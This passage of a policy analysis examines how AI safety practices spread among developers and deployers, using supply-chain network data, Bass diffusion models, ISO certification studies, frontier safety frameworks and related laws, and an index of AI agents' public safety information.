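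After merging different names for the same organization, Cen and colleagues had 9,699 organizations and 20,228 pairs with at least one tie, or an average of 4.2 partners per organization. For most of their analyses, they dropped organizations with fewer than three recorded relationships, which left 4,520.

The table shows the seven organizations with the largest number of established business ties. Mutual ties, such as partnerships, are counted twice, once in each direction, so the number of distinct partners is smaller than the number of ties. The last column counts partners in other "communities", which are clusters that an algorithm finds by grouping organizations with many partners in common.

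| Organization | Business ties | Provisions only | Organizations up to two steps downstream | Partners in other communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,345 | 426 | 1,773 | 574 |
| NVIDIA | 1,163 | 275 | 1,817 | 443 |
| Microsoft | 1,031 | 331 | 1,737 | 459 |
| OpenAI | 981 | 311 | 1,569 | 496 |
| Anthropic | 771 | 236 | 1,598 | 350 |
| Amazon | 522 | 198 | 1,660 | 263 |
| Meta | 488 | 146 | 1,568 | 277 |

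Google has the most ties, NVIDIA reaches the most organizations downstream, and OpenAI has the highest PageRank, a measure that gives more weight to ties with well-connected organizations. Downstream reach varies much less than the number of ties. xAI has only 206 ties but reaches 1,173 organizations within two steps, presumably because some of its direct partners are hubs. Ranking firms by downstream reach would therefore hardly distinguish hubs from their partners.

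Another measure, SpringRank, orders organizations by how far upstream they are. For provisions, chip and infrastructure companies such as TSMC and Groq are at the top, while US government agencies, Uber and Salesforce are near the bottom. OpenAI and Anthropic are in between because they buy computing power and sell access to models.

The largest communities reflect geography and products. OpenAI and Microsoft are in one with AMD, Oracle and SoftBank, while Anthropic is in another with Amazon, Salesforce and US federal agencies. DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei share a third. About 55% of ties connect organizations in different communities, and the organizations with the most ties overall also have the most of these. Cen and colleagues treat these organizations as possible chokepoints, because a failure at one could disrupt several communities. They could also spread a safety practice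 from one community to another.

Ties between companies are very unevenly distributed. The top 10% of companies account for 80% of the recorded activity. The Gini coefficient is 0.835, on a scale where 0 means all companies are equally active and 1 means one company has all the activity. Inequality is highest for computing hardware (0.881) and models (0.873), and lowest for data (0.764).

The number of organizations and ties has risen steadily, most sharply from late 2024 to early 2025. Both the Gini coefficient and the share of the top 10% fell during 2023 and then rose, and Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is increasing. They also cite a rise in the effective number of companies, which is the number of equally active companies that would produce the same concentration index. By their definition, a higher number means less concentration, so the trend is less clear than they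 suggest.

Some ties last for years. Microsoft and OpenAI appear together in all 48 months, and Anthropic and Google in 44. But the network Bass equations assume that all ties are fixed. This network grows so quickly that a count of a firm's ties may go out of date while a practice is still slowly spreading.

### Why the search makes hubs look larger

The map overstates the gap in ties between the model providers and other organizations. Each seed could bring in up to 60 search results a month, while any other organization appears only if a document found for a seed mentions it. Two small firms that work together will usually be missing from the map, even if their relationship is public.

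A search like this can make hubs appear where there are none. Suppose that 1,000 firms have ten partners each, chosen at random, and a researcher records all the ties of 36 seed firms and no others. The seeds will correctly appear with ten ties each. About 300 other firms will appear as their partners, and 84% of those will seem to have only one tie. The seeds will therefore look like hubs, even though every firm has ten ties.

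Cen and colleagues warn that the choice of seeds skews all their rankings, and their results show signs of this. All fifteen organizations with the most business ties are seeds. When lawsuits, regulation and proposed deals also count, the only non-seed in the top fifteen is the US federal agencies as a group. Microsoft and Google surely have far more partners than most firms, but we can't tell from the map how they compare with a large integrator such as Accenture, which was not a seed.

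Errors about the least-connected deployers matter more for forecasting saturation, because those deployers adopt last. A hospital's ties to a local integrator will mostly be missing from the map, so the hospital may seem to have only one tie, to a large vendor. The missing ties also make the network look more disassortative than it is, and hubs have a shorter lead in disassortative networks. Dropping organizations with fewer than three recorded relationships removes more than half of the population, including many of the firms a saturation forecast depends on.

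Cen and colleagues report neither a degree distribution nor a correlation between the degrees of partners. A forecaster could calculate both from their public dataset, but its seeding would distort the results. A forecaster might do better to choose deployers at random and ask each to name its vendors, integrators and customers.

### Reported deals and real influence

Even a complete record of business ties would not show which firms influence each other. A firm can imitate a partner's safety testing only if someone at the firm knows about it, and a press release about a deal doesn't show that anyone does. About 80% of the ties in a given month appear in just one document. Some of these will be close working relationships that attracted little attention, but others may be single purchases.

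Some recorded ties are clearly not channels for a safety practice. One chain of data ties runs from the data company Scale AI to Meta and then to the news site TechCrunch, but the last tie is Meta answering TechCrunch's questions about how it uses people's images to train AI. A chain of model ties runs from OpenAI through Google Cloud to Adobe, but the evidence for the last step is that Adobe uses Google's own models, so nothing from OpenAI needs to have reached Adobe.

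Cen and colleagues also exclude competitive ties from their main analysis, although a firm deciding whether to pay for a safety audit may watch its competitors more closely than its suppliers.

Ties that concern safety directly are a better place to start. Cen and colleagues tag each tie with up to three topics, and the ties tagged "AI safety" involve only 264 organizations. Anthropic has 91 of these ties, Google 79 and OpenAI 72. The AI security ties involve 413 organizations. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition, has the most of these ties, 202, which is twice as many as Anthropic, the most connected company. If members learn about security practices through the alliance, a forecaster who counts only ties between companies will miss an important hub.

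### How rarely networks follow a power law

The hub leads in earlier sections come from scale-free networks, in which the number of ties per node follows a power law with exponent gamma. In *Scale-free networks are rare*, Broido and Clauset (2019) tested how common such networks are among 928 biological, social, technological, transport and information networks. For each network's degree distribution, they found the part of the upper tail that best fitted a power law and tested whether a power law was plausible there. They then fitted four other distributions to the same part and compared their fit with the power law's.

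Only 4% of the networks met the strictest standard, which requires the power law to hold up, with gamma between 2 and 3, in nearly all of a network's degree distributions. 10% met a standard that requires this in only half of the distributions. Nearly half (49%) showed no evidence of a power law even by the loosest standards. A log-normal distribution, which also has a long tail of well-connected members, fitted at least as well as the power law in 88% of cases. Power laws did this poorly even though the method favored them by testing only the part of each distribution they fit best. Social networks were at best weakly scale-free, while a few biological and technological networks passed the stricter tests.

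Other researchers disagree about what this means. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) uses a test from physics that compares smaller samples of the same network and finds that many real networks behave as scale-free networks of limited size should. Holme (2019) argues in the commentary *Rare and everywhere* that the topic would not have to be controversial if researchers adjusted their terminology.

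Testing whether the existing map of the AI supply chain is scale-free would reveal little about the whole industry. *Extended Scale-Free Networks* (2019) points out that part of a scale-free network is not itself strictly scale-free, so the map could fail the test even if the whole industry would pass. The map could also pass because of how it was seeded.

The concentration figures are not a good reason to put a gamma of 2.1 into the Bass equations, even though they closely match a power law with that exponent. They count a pair of companies again for every month in which a document mentions them, and the seeding adds inequality of its own. In a pure power law, the Gini coefficient equals 1/(2 × gamma − 3), so a Gini of 0.835 implies a gamma of about 2.1. The top 10% of companies should then have 81% of the activity, and Cen and colleagues report 80%. A log-normal distribution with the same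 Gini would give the top 10% a 75% share.

The forecaster doesn't need gamma, because under random mixing the earlier formula for adoption by degree holds for any degree distribution. Hubs adopt first in a log-normal network too. Only the table that converts gamma into a hub lead depends on it. With a reliable sample of firms, the forecaster can put the observed share of firms with each number of ties directly into the equations. A few dozen AI developers would be too few to estimate gamma reliably, since even the "weak" standard of Broido and Clauset requires at least 50 members in the part of the distribution that follows the power law.

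Directed ties complicate this further. In their preprint, Broido and Clauset (2018) extract three degree distributions from a directed network, for incoming ties, outgoing ties and all ties. A vendor may have a thousand customers but only five suppliers, and the Bass equations give very different results depending on which number is used as its degree.

### Suppliers influencing customers, or customers influencing suppliers

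The network Bass equation assumes that influence runs both ways along every tie. If it runs only one way, then k should count only the ties through which others can influence the firm. The yearly rate of adoption becomes

p + b × (number of such ties) × (share of those partners that have adopted)

where b is the influence of a single tie.

Suppose a vendor has 1,000 customers that buy from no other vendor, and the customers copy the vendor but the vendor ignores them. The vendor then adopts only through outside influence, however many customers it has. With p = 0.03, its chance of having adopted is 26% after ten years and doesn't reach 50% until year 23. If the vendor's adoption raises each customer's adoption rate by 0.4 per year, 41% of customers should have adopted after ten years on average. The vendor is the best-connected firm in this network, but at that point it is less likely to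 have adopted than any given customer.

Now suppose that each customer that has adopted raises the vendor's rate by 0.01 per year. The vendor's chance of having adopted then reaches 50% after about two years, when about 60 customers have adopted. Weak pressure from each customer is enough to give the vendor a long lead, provided that the pressure adds up across many customers.

For the largest AI companies, the influence of individual partners probably doesn't add up fully. Google has 574 partners outside its own community alone, almost 140 times the average number of partners. If all of them influenced Google as the network Bass equation assumes, with q = 0.4, Google would adopt on average only about two months after a tenth of them had. A large company is unlikely to introduce a costly testing program that quickly, whatever its customers do.

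The direction of influence also determines which firms to watch for early adoption. If customers influence suppliers, vendors with many customers should adopt early. If suppliers influence customers, the early adopters should be firms with many suppliers, such as an integrator that combines tools from twenty vendors. Such an integrator may adopt early without much effect on other firms, because when influence runs in only one direction, the firms that adopt first are not the same as the firms that others copy.

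The arrows in Cen and colleagues' data show who supplies, pays for or depends on what, so a forecaster has to decide separately who influences whom for each safety practice. For a provision, the arrow points from the supplier to the customer, while for a one-sided dependency it points from the user to the firm whose product it uses. When the chipmaker SK hynix uses NVIDIA's software to model its factories, for example, the arrow runs from SK hynix's parent group to NVIDIA.

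### Imitation, contract demands and inherited defaults

A practice can pass between two firms because one copies the other, requires it of the other, or builds it into a product the other already uses. Guler, Guillén and Macpherson (2002) made similar distinctions in *Global Competition, Institutions, and the Diffusion of Organizational Practices*, a study of quality certificates in 85 countries. They separated coercive effects (a powerful organization demands a practice), normative effects (shared professional standards encourage it) and mimetic effects (firms copy others).

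The Bass term qF was designed for imitation and represents contract demands only roughly. If each adopting customer has a fixed yearly chance of requiring the practice, the vendor's rate of adoption rises with the number of adopting customers, as it does with imitation. But a customer can usually add a requirement only when its contract comes up for renewal. If contracts last three years and started at random times, a vendor with one demanding customer waits 18 months on average for the first renewal, while a vendor with twenty waits about seven weeks. Vendors with many demanding customers still tend to adopt earlier, but every vendor with at least one faces the demand within three years. Under a constant yearly rate, some would wait much longer.

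When a government requires all its suppliers to follow a practice after a certain date, the requirement doesn't depend on how many others have adopted it. It therefore belongs in the model's term for outside influence, p, which would have to rise on that date.

Inheritance occurs when a vendor changes a default setting and its customers' systems change with it. The Bass term can't represent this, because it assumes that each firm adopts at its own time. Suppose that 20% of 5,000 deployers already log their AI system's actions for safety reviews, and a vendor that serves 1,000 of them turns logging on for all its customers. If 20% of those customers were already logging, the other 800 are new adopters, and total adoption jumps from 20% to 36% in a day. With p = 0.03 and q = 0.4, the plain Bass model would take about 1.6 years to produce the same increase. A forecaster who fitted the model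 to these data would mistake the jump for strong imitation and predict that the remaining deployers will soon follow, although customers of other vendors may have no reason to.

Such jumps could be large, since many AI agents rely on one of three model families. Adoption can also drop suddenly, because a vendor that turns the default off again removes the practice from every customer who hadn't chosen it separately. The vendor's own adoption gives no early warning unless the vendor announces the change in advance. It makes more sense to forecast when each major vendor will change its default, then add its customers to the total on that date. The forecaster would also have to decide whether to count deployers that have never looked at the setting as adopters.

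### What firm data show about AI adoption and certification

According to Roman and Bertolotti, Dahlke and colleagues (2024) applied an epidemic-type model to over 380,000 firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland to identify how firms come to adopt AI and other digital technologies. But firms that learn from their partners how to use AI don't necessarily learn from them how to test it, so the ties that lead a firm to deploy AI may have little effect on when it adopts a safety practice.

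Management standards are closer to safety practices because they cost money, change how a firm works and bring benefits that outsiders can't easily see. ISO 9000 is a family of international standards for quality management, and ISO 14000 is its environmental counterpart. By December 2003, more than 560,000 sites in 152 countries had ISO 9000 certificates.

Corbett (2006), in *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains*, used a survey of more than 5,000 firms in nine countries to test a common account of how the standard spread. In that account, European firms were the first to seek certification in large numbers. They then required it of their suppliers, including those abroad, and the standard later spread to other firms in the suppliers' countries. The survey results were consistent with certification having spread partly from customers to suppliers. If AI safety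 practices spread the same way, vendors with many customers would tend to adopt them early, although in this account the first customers to adopt did so before their suppliers.

Different standards may spread through different ties. Albuquerque, Bronnenberg and Corbett (2007), in *A Spatiotemporal Analysis of the Global Diffusion of ISO 9000*, fitted a diffusion model with several possible networks between countries, using nine years of data from 56 countries. Including influence between countries improved both the fit and the predictions. Both standards spread mainly between countries that were close together or had another tie, which was trade for ISO 9000 and cultural similarity for ISO 14000. If two similar standards followed different networks, a forecaster shouldn't assume that an evaluation suite and a safety framework will spread through the same ties.

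Albuquerque and colleagues also found that certification spread faster in countries that started later. The Bass model's constant q doesn't allow for this, so a forecast based on the first countries would have overestimated how long the later ones would take to reach saturation. Late deployers of AI might similarly adopt faster than early ones if tools and advice improve in the meantime, which would partly offset the slow finish that the network model predicts.

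Delmas and Montiel (2008) found that trade had no significant effect on the spread of ISO 14001, the main ISO 14000 standard, among chemical firms in 113 countries from 2000 to 2003. Adoption was higher where firms had experience with earlier voluntary standards, where the government was committed to such standards, and where international nongovernmental organizations were active. For AI, this suggests recording which deployers already hold other certificates, since these firms may adopt early regardless of their ties.

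The effect of customer pressure may also depend on how well governments regulate. In *Signaling Environmental Stewardship in the Shadow of Weak Governance*, Berliner and Prakash examined ISO 14001 in 129 countries from 1997 to 2009. They hypothesized that firms use certificates to reassure foreign customers and investors, but only in countries with poor regulation. If AI deployers behave the same way, business ties should matter most for practices that no regulator enforces well.

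Delmas and Montes Sancho (2011) point out that earlier studies of ISO 14001 mostly covered its first years or a single industry. They used eleven years of data, which let them compare early and later phases of the standard's spread. A value of p estimated from the first few years of a safety practice may not hold when the last deployers adopt.

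## How safety frameworks spread among large AI developers

Safety frameworks allow a direct test of whether AI firms copy each other, because few firms have adopted them and the frameworks have publication dates. Most of the adopters are well-connected firms, or hubs. The dates since 2023 look much more like responses to a deadline than like imitation.

### Twelve frameworks and one deadline

METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined afterwards. The signatories promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

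| Period | New frameworks | Total | Outside events |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | 1 | METR introduces the idea |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | 2 | UK summit the month before |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | 3 | Seoul summit |
| June to August 2024 | Magic, Naver | 5 | None |
| February to March 2025 | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA | 12 | Paris summit |
| April to December 2025 | None | 12 | EU duties begin in August |

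The total was probably still twelve in mid-2026. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists the same six signatories as METR as having no framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to June 3, 2026, still recommends that two of the six, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), publish one.

Imitation alone could hardly have caused seven of the twelve frameworks to appear around the Paris deadline. Before then, five of the twenty signatories had published. With p = 0.03 and q = 0.4, the Bass equation gives each of the other fifteen a yearly adoption rate of 0.13, or about one new framework every six months across the group. Even if q were ten times as large, the equation would predict only one or two a month.

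Adoption then stopped when imitation should have been strongest. Twelve of the twenty signatories had adopted frameworks, six had not, and the other two, IBM and Samsung, had published related documents. The same constants give each of the six remaining firms an adoption rate of 0.27 per year. At that rate, the chance that none of them would publish a framework in the ten months to December 2025 is about 26%, so the pause is only weak evidence against imitation.

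The first three frameworks look more like imitation, since they came from close competitors within eight months. But all three firms could have taken the idea directly from METR. The British government had also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023.

The seven organizations with the most business ties on the supply-chain map by Cen and colleagues, including Google and Meta, all signed the Seoul commitments. By August 2024, three of these seven hubs had published safety frameworks, compared with two of the thirteen other signatories. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five. By March 2025, all seven hubs had published frameworks, compared with five of the other thirteen, which would happen by chance only about one time in a hundred.

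So hubs were more likely to keep the promise, although their ties may not be the reason. They are also among the richest signatories, and governments and journalists watch them closely. Within the group of seven, the order of adoption doesn't follow the number of ties. Anthropic, which has the fifth most ties, published first, about a year and a half before NVIDIA, which has the second most. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, published before Microsoft and Amazon.

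Watching these hubs would also have given no warning of the peak, because four of the seven published their frameworks around the Paris deadline, when total adoption peaked too. A forecaster could have predicted the peak better from the deadline in the Seoul commitments.

### Pressure aimed at the largest firms

Governments have since turned the promise to publish into a legal duty for the largest developers, and have begun to add audits.

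| Measure | Who is covered | Main requirement | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks | Give a framework to the EU's AI Office | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers above a compute and a revenue threshold | Publish a framework and follow it | January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers above the same thresholds | Publish a framework, follow it and file a disclosure statement | January 2027 |
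| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Annual independent audits, from 2028 | Start of 2027 |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Hire an external auditor | By December 31, 2026 |

California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The law, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. Only large frontier developers must publish a framework, while smaller frontier developers must publish a shorter report with each new model.

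New York at first defined large developers differently from California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes an amendment that adopted California's revenue threshold, delayed enforcement until January 2027 and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. For a company with revenue just above the threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. If the law changes what such companies do, fear of bad publicity or stricter laws may be a bigger reason than the fine.

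Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

A forecaster who counts only published safety frameworks may miss some adopters. As Stelling and colleagues explain, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing the EU's code of practice, which requires them to give a framework to the AI Office. Mistral has signed the code, so it may have a framework that it hasn't published.

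In the Bass model, these laws act as outside influence, p, aimed at hubs. Once a law takes effect, it raises p for every covered firm but not for firms below its thresholds. The laws select firms by compute and revenue rather than ties, but the firms above both thresholds are mostly the best-connected ones. As when an advertiser targets hubs, early adoption by these firms then gives hardly any information about other firms.

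The sharp cutoff is deliberate, as SB 53 lists "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" among its aims. The laws apply even less to deployers. Both define "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party, so a hospital that uses an AI assistant for its own nurses isn't deploying a model in this sense. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight*, which describes the RAISE Act before its amendment, notes that the act doesn't regulate deployers as a separate class.

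The group of covered firms will probably grow even if the thresholds stay the same, because training runs and revenues are growing. The thresholds may also change, because from January 2027 California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend updates. The compute total includes fine-tuning (further training) that a developer applies to an earlier model, which could eventually matter to large deployers. It is unclear from the text whether a large company that fine-tunes another firm's frontier model becomes a frontier developer.

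These laws came after the largest firms had adopted frameworks, and partly because they had. SB 53 states that major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough. The New York State Senate's bill copies this passage almost word for word. In the plain Bass model, earlier adopters have no effect on p, but here voluntary adoption by a few hubs gave legislators a practice to require. Early adoption by hubs could therefore affect, through legislation, deployers with no business ties to them, but only if lawmakers extend the duty beyond large developers.

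SB 53 probably added few new adopters, since the best-known developers above its thresholds had already published frameworks. Its effect is easier to see in revisions to existing frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. In December 2025, the month before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic also issued a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework", which a forecaster would mistake for a new adoption if they counted documents instead of firms.

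The White House accord applies to the companies that signed it, with no size threshold. President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed it in September 2026 (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). All six companies already had safety frameworks. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding", and its text suggests that turning its steps into law may later make sense.

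In December, the six companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. No date is set for the auditors to finish their work, so the number of companies that have hired auditors will rise before the number that have passed an audit.

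If six firms hire auditors by the same date, that again won't show whether any of them imitated the others. Microsoft and Amazon could provide better evidence. Both attended the White House meeting but didn't sign (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’*), and both have about as many business ties as the signatories. If they hire auditors in 2027 without having promised to, they may be copying their competitors. They may also be preparing for the audits in Illinois, so a forecaster would need to check the reasons they give.

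### What the frameworks contain

A count of twelve frameworks does not distinguish a detailed document from a vague one. METR compared the twelve on nine common elements.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on how people can use a model | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A process for updates | 12 |
| Security against theft of the model | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
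| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| A schedule for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Only six firms' frameworks have all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon's has eight and Cohere's has four. If adoption means having all nine, half of the firms that published frameworks don't count as adopters. The elements that every framework includes are the ones that interfere least with a product launch, but METR's comparison doesn't show why firms left out the others.

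Stelling and colleagues measured depth more finely by scoring each framework from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Low scores are not surprising, because the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods.

Comparing frameworks with what AI developers have already written is a more useful measure of diffusion. A firm that adopted the highest-scoring practice among the twelve firms on each criterion would score 51%. Sixty percent of the Seoul signatories have published a framework, but the median framework scores only about a third of what a firm could reach by copying its peers.

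The seven firms that published around the Paris deadline have a median score of 18%, slightly below the 20% of the five earlier firms, even though the later firms could learn from the earlier frameworks. All seven score well below Anthropic and OpenAI. The comparison is a little unfair, because Anthropic and OpenAI had both revised their frameworks by the time of the scoring. It still suggests that later firms copied the idea of a framework more readily than its strongest parts.

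How much a firm could gain by copying its peers also depends on the subject. In risk governance, which covers matters such as audits and board oversight, the median score is 20%, and a firm that copied the best of its peers would reach 75%. In risk analysis and evaluation, which includes stating how much risk is acceptable, the median is 17%, and the same copying would bring a firm to only 28%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that firms may not have adopted governance practices that already exist, while the methods needed for risk analysis may not exist yet. The Bass model could describe how governance practices spread, but it can't predict when someone will invent a new method.

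Some good practices start at less well-known developers. On 24 of the 65 criteria, a firm other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta scores highest. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, scores highest on external audits because it commits to one every year. SaferAI, which conducted the study, helped G42 write its framework, and this may have made the framework fit the criteria better. Firms with less capable models may also find it easier to make ambitious commitments, since they rarely have to act on them.

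The Future of Life Institute's index for summer 2026 covers a different group of nine firms, including three Chinese ones. A panel of seven experts gave Anthropic's framework a B−, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C and Meta's a C−. xAI, which had published a framework, received a D, only slightly above the D− given to Z.ai and Alibaba, which had not. The institute attributes the grades of these two Chinese firms largely to their country's regulations.

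Like the institute, Stelling and colleagues rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but the two rankings differ on Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one percentage point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments. Their scores cover only written promises, which firms don't always keep. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results), although xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results.

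### Weakened commitments

Some developers have weakened their frameworks after publishing them. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to letting outside experts test its safeguards. In the final version, from August, it says only that it "may" give such experts unredacted versions of its publications. xAI also changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency to "may notify", and it removed specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack abilities.

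Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework is vaguer in some places than version 2.0. Version 2.0 had a threshold for models that substantially speed up AI research, with a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. Version 3.0 refers to "historical rates" without giving a number. It also allows the company to justify a release by arguing that the model adds little risk beyond that of competitors' models. But it covers more risks than version 2.0, including manipulation and misalignment.

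The most important changes concern commitments to pause. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, which METR dates to February 2026, removed the company's commitment to pause unilaterally. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, which its reviewers called a "moving goalpost".

Anthropic published a long explanation of its change. Stelling and colleagues praise this as more transparent than the revisions by xAI and Google DeepMind, for which they found no clear justification. They also report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that fixed thresholds could disadvantage careful developers if competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would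 support a pause. All three made this conditional on other leading companies, including Chinese ones, stopping at the same time.

The argument is reasonable for a single firm, since a pause by one developer may achieve little if its rivals continue. But it makes each firm's safeguards depend on the least careful of its serious competitors. Meta's threshold, for example, applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a threat. If another company releases an equally dangerous model first, Meta's model no longer meets that condition.

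The Bass model can't represent these changes. A firm that weakens its framework remains an adopter, so the total stays at twelve. The extension that lets adopters quit doesn't help much, because it would count a firm that dropped one commitment as having dropped its whole framework. Imitation in the model also only makes firms more likely to adopt, but when firms measure their safeguards against competitors, one firm's retreat can make others retreat too.

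A forecaster can track individual commitments instead of counting frameworks. METR counted eight frameworks with conditions for halting development, including those of all four companies that the institute criticizes. Excluding weakened pledges leaves only the frameworks of Magic, G42, Microsoft and NVIDIA. So adoption of this commitment among the largest developers seems to be falling while the number of frameworks stays the same.

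Future changes should be easier to date because SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The justifications could show whether firms weaken commitments because of competitors.

### What twenty firms can show about a curve

Twelve adoption dates are too few to estimate a Bass curve. Seven of them also come from one deadline, so those seven are closer to one observation than to seven independent ones.

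Fitting the curve anyway could have produced a very wrong forecast. Between August 2024 and March 2025, the share of Seoul signatories with a framework rose from 25% to 60%. If imitation alone had caused this rise, the imitation coefficient q would have been about 2.6 per year, and eighteen signatories (90%) would have published frameworks by November 2025. In December 2025, only twelve had done so, the same number as in March.

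The adoption rate also depends on which firms are counted. All twelve publishers signed the Seoul commitments, so the 60% measures how many firms kept a promise to publish. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed and have not published a framework. Five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index (56%) have published one. Neither figure is a good estimate of how many developers would adopt a framework without having promised to, and an estimate for deployers would be a guess.

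The record can show the timing of adoption around known events. With so few firms, a forecaster can list each one, note which laws and promises apply to it and from when, and estimate its chance of adopting by a given date, without having to estimate the Bass model's q. This method would have predicted the burst of adoption in February 2025, and it now predicts that up to six companies will hire auditors in December 2026.

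Frameworks could still spread to deployers if developers required customers to adopt them, but none of the nine common elements METR lists is such a requirement. Cohere's framework, for example, offers customers guidance on managing AI risk and support for extra tests before they launch a product, but customers don't have to follow the guidance or run the tests. A hospital that buys a model from one of the twelve firms may benefit from the vendor's tests and safeguards, but it doesn't have to adopt any safety practice of its own.

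## How evaluation suites and safety documentation reach deployers

A deployer that builds on another firm's model can run safety tests on its own system or rely on its vendor's results. Public records contain much more about vendors than about deployers. Some of the most detailed records cover AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser or a customer database.

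### Safety information on 30 AI agents

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded public information about 30 agents as of December 31, 2025. They used language models to find 95 candidates and kept those that were prominent, could act with little oversight, and could handle general tasks without any programming by the user. An agent counted as prominent if it had heavy search traffic or a large following on the code-sharing site GitHub, or if its developer was worth at least $1 billion, belonged to certain industry groups, or had signed certain safety commitments.

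Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, and at least one other annotator reviewed each entry. They used documents, websites and demonstrations, but they didn't test how the agents behave.

Eight of the fields concern safety: guardrails, isolation from other systems, types of risk evaluated, internal safety results, outside testing, benchmark scores, rewards for reporting bugs, and known incidents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries in these fields (56%). They found safety evaluations of the agent itself, rather than the model inside it, for only four agents: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

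The count of four may be too high. A case study in the same paper lists only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as having a dedicated system card, a document describing an AI system and its test results. The evidence for Claude Code is a section on agentic misuse in the system card for the model Claude Opus 4.5.

Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Five of the agents come from Chinese developers, which run their own models, so "nearly all" probably means about 25.

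The list of developers on the AI Agent Index website allows a rough comparison of agents by who made the underlying model, which the paper doesn't provide. Fifteen agents run on their developers' own models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic make ten of these, and Chinese developers make the other five. The remaining fifteen agents rely mainly on other companies' models, although some of their developers, such as IBM and Microsoft, also train models. Fourteen companies make these fifteen agents (Perplexity makes two), and all fourteen companies are deployers as well as vendors.

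All four agent evaluations come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. These companies also make the only three agents with documented outside testing (Claude, ChatGPT and Codex). The published totals don't break down the safety fields by company, but the totals for each type of agent suggest a similar pattern.

| Type of agent | Agents | Run on the developer's own models | Safety fields with no public information |
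|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | 10 | 44% |
| Browser | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| Enterprise | 13 | 2 | 66% |

Companies that train their own models aren't always open about safety, however. Moonshot AI, which trains its own, has public information in only one of the eight safety fields, the same number as Manus, which uses other companies' models. Claude Code is the only agent with public information in all eight.

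The three companies behind the four evaluations are also among the best-connected on the supply-chain map by Cen and colleagues, which is consistent with well-connected firms adopting first. But Microsoft has more recorded ties than OpenAI or Anthropic, and none of the four evaluations covers its agent builder, Copilot Studio. Companies that train models already have staff and software for testing them, which may matter more than how many partners the companies have.

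### Tests that nobody publishes

Staufer and colleagues write "None found" in the index when they found no public information and reserve "None" for confirmed absence, so a company marked "None found" may still have run tests. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. Some vendors may show test reports to customers under confidentiality agreements. HubSpot, which sells business software, reports that a security firm tried to break into its agent platform, but has published neither the method nor the results.

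Eight agents had known incidents or reported security concerns. Up to 22 of the 135 blanks may therefore be good news, since they could mean that nobody has reported an incident.

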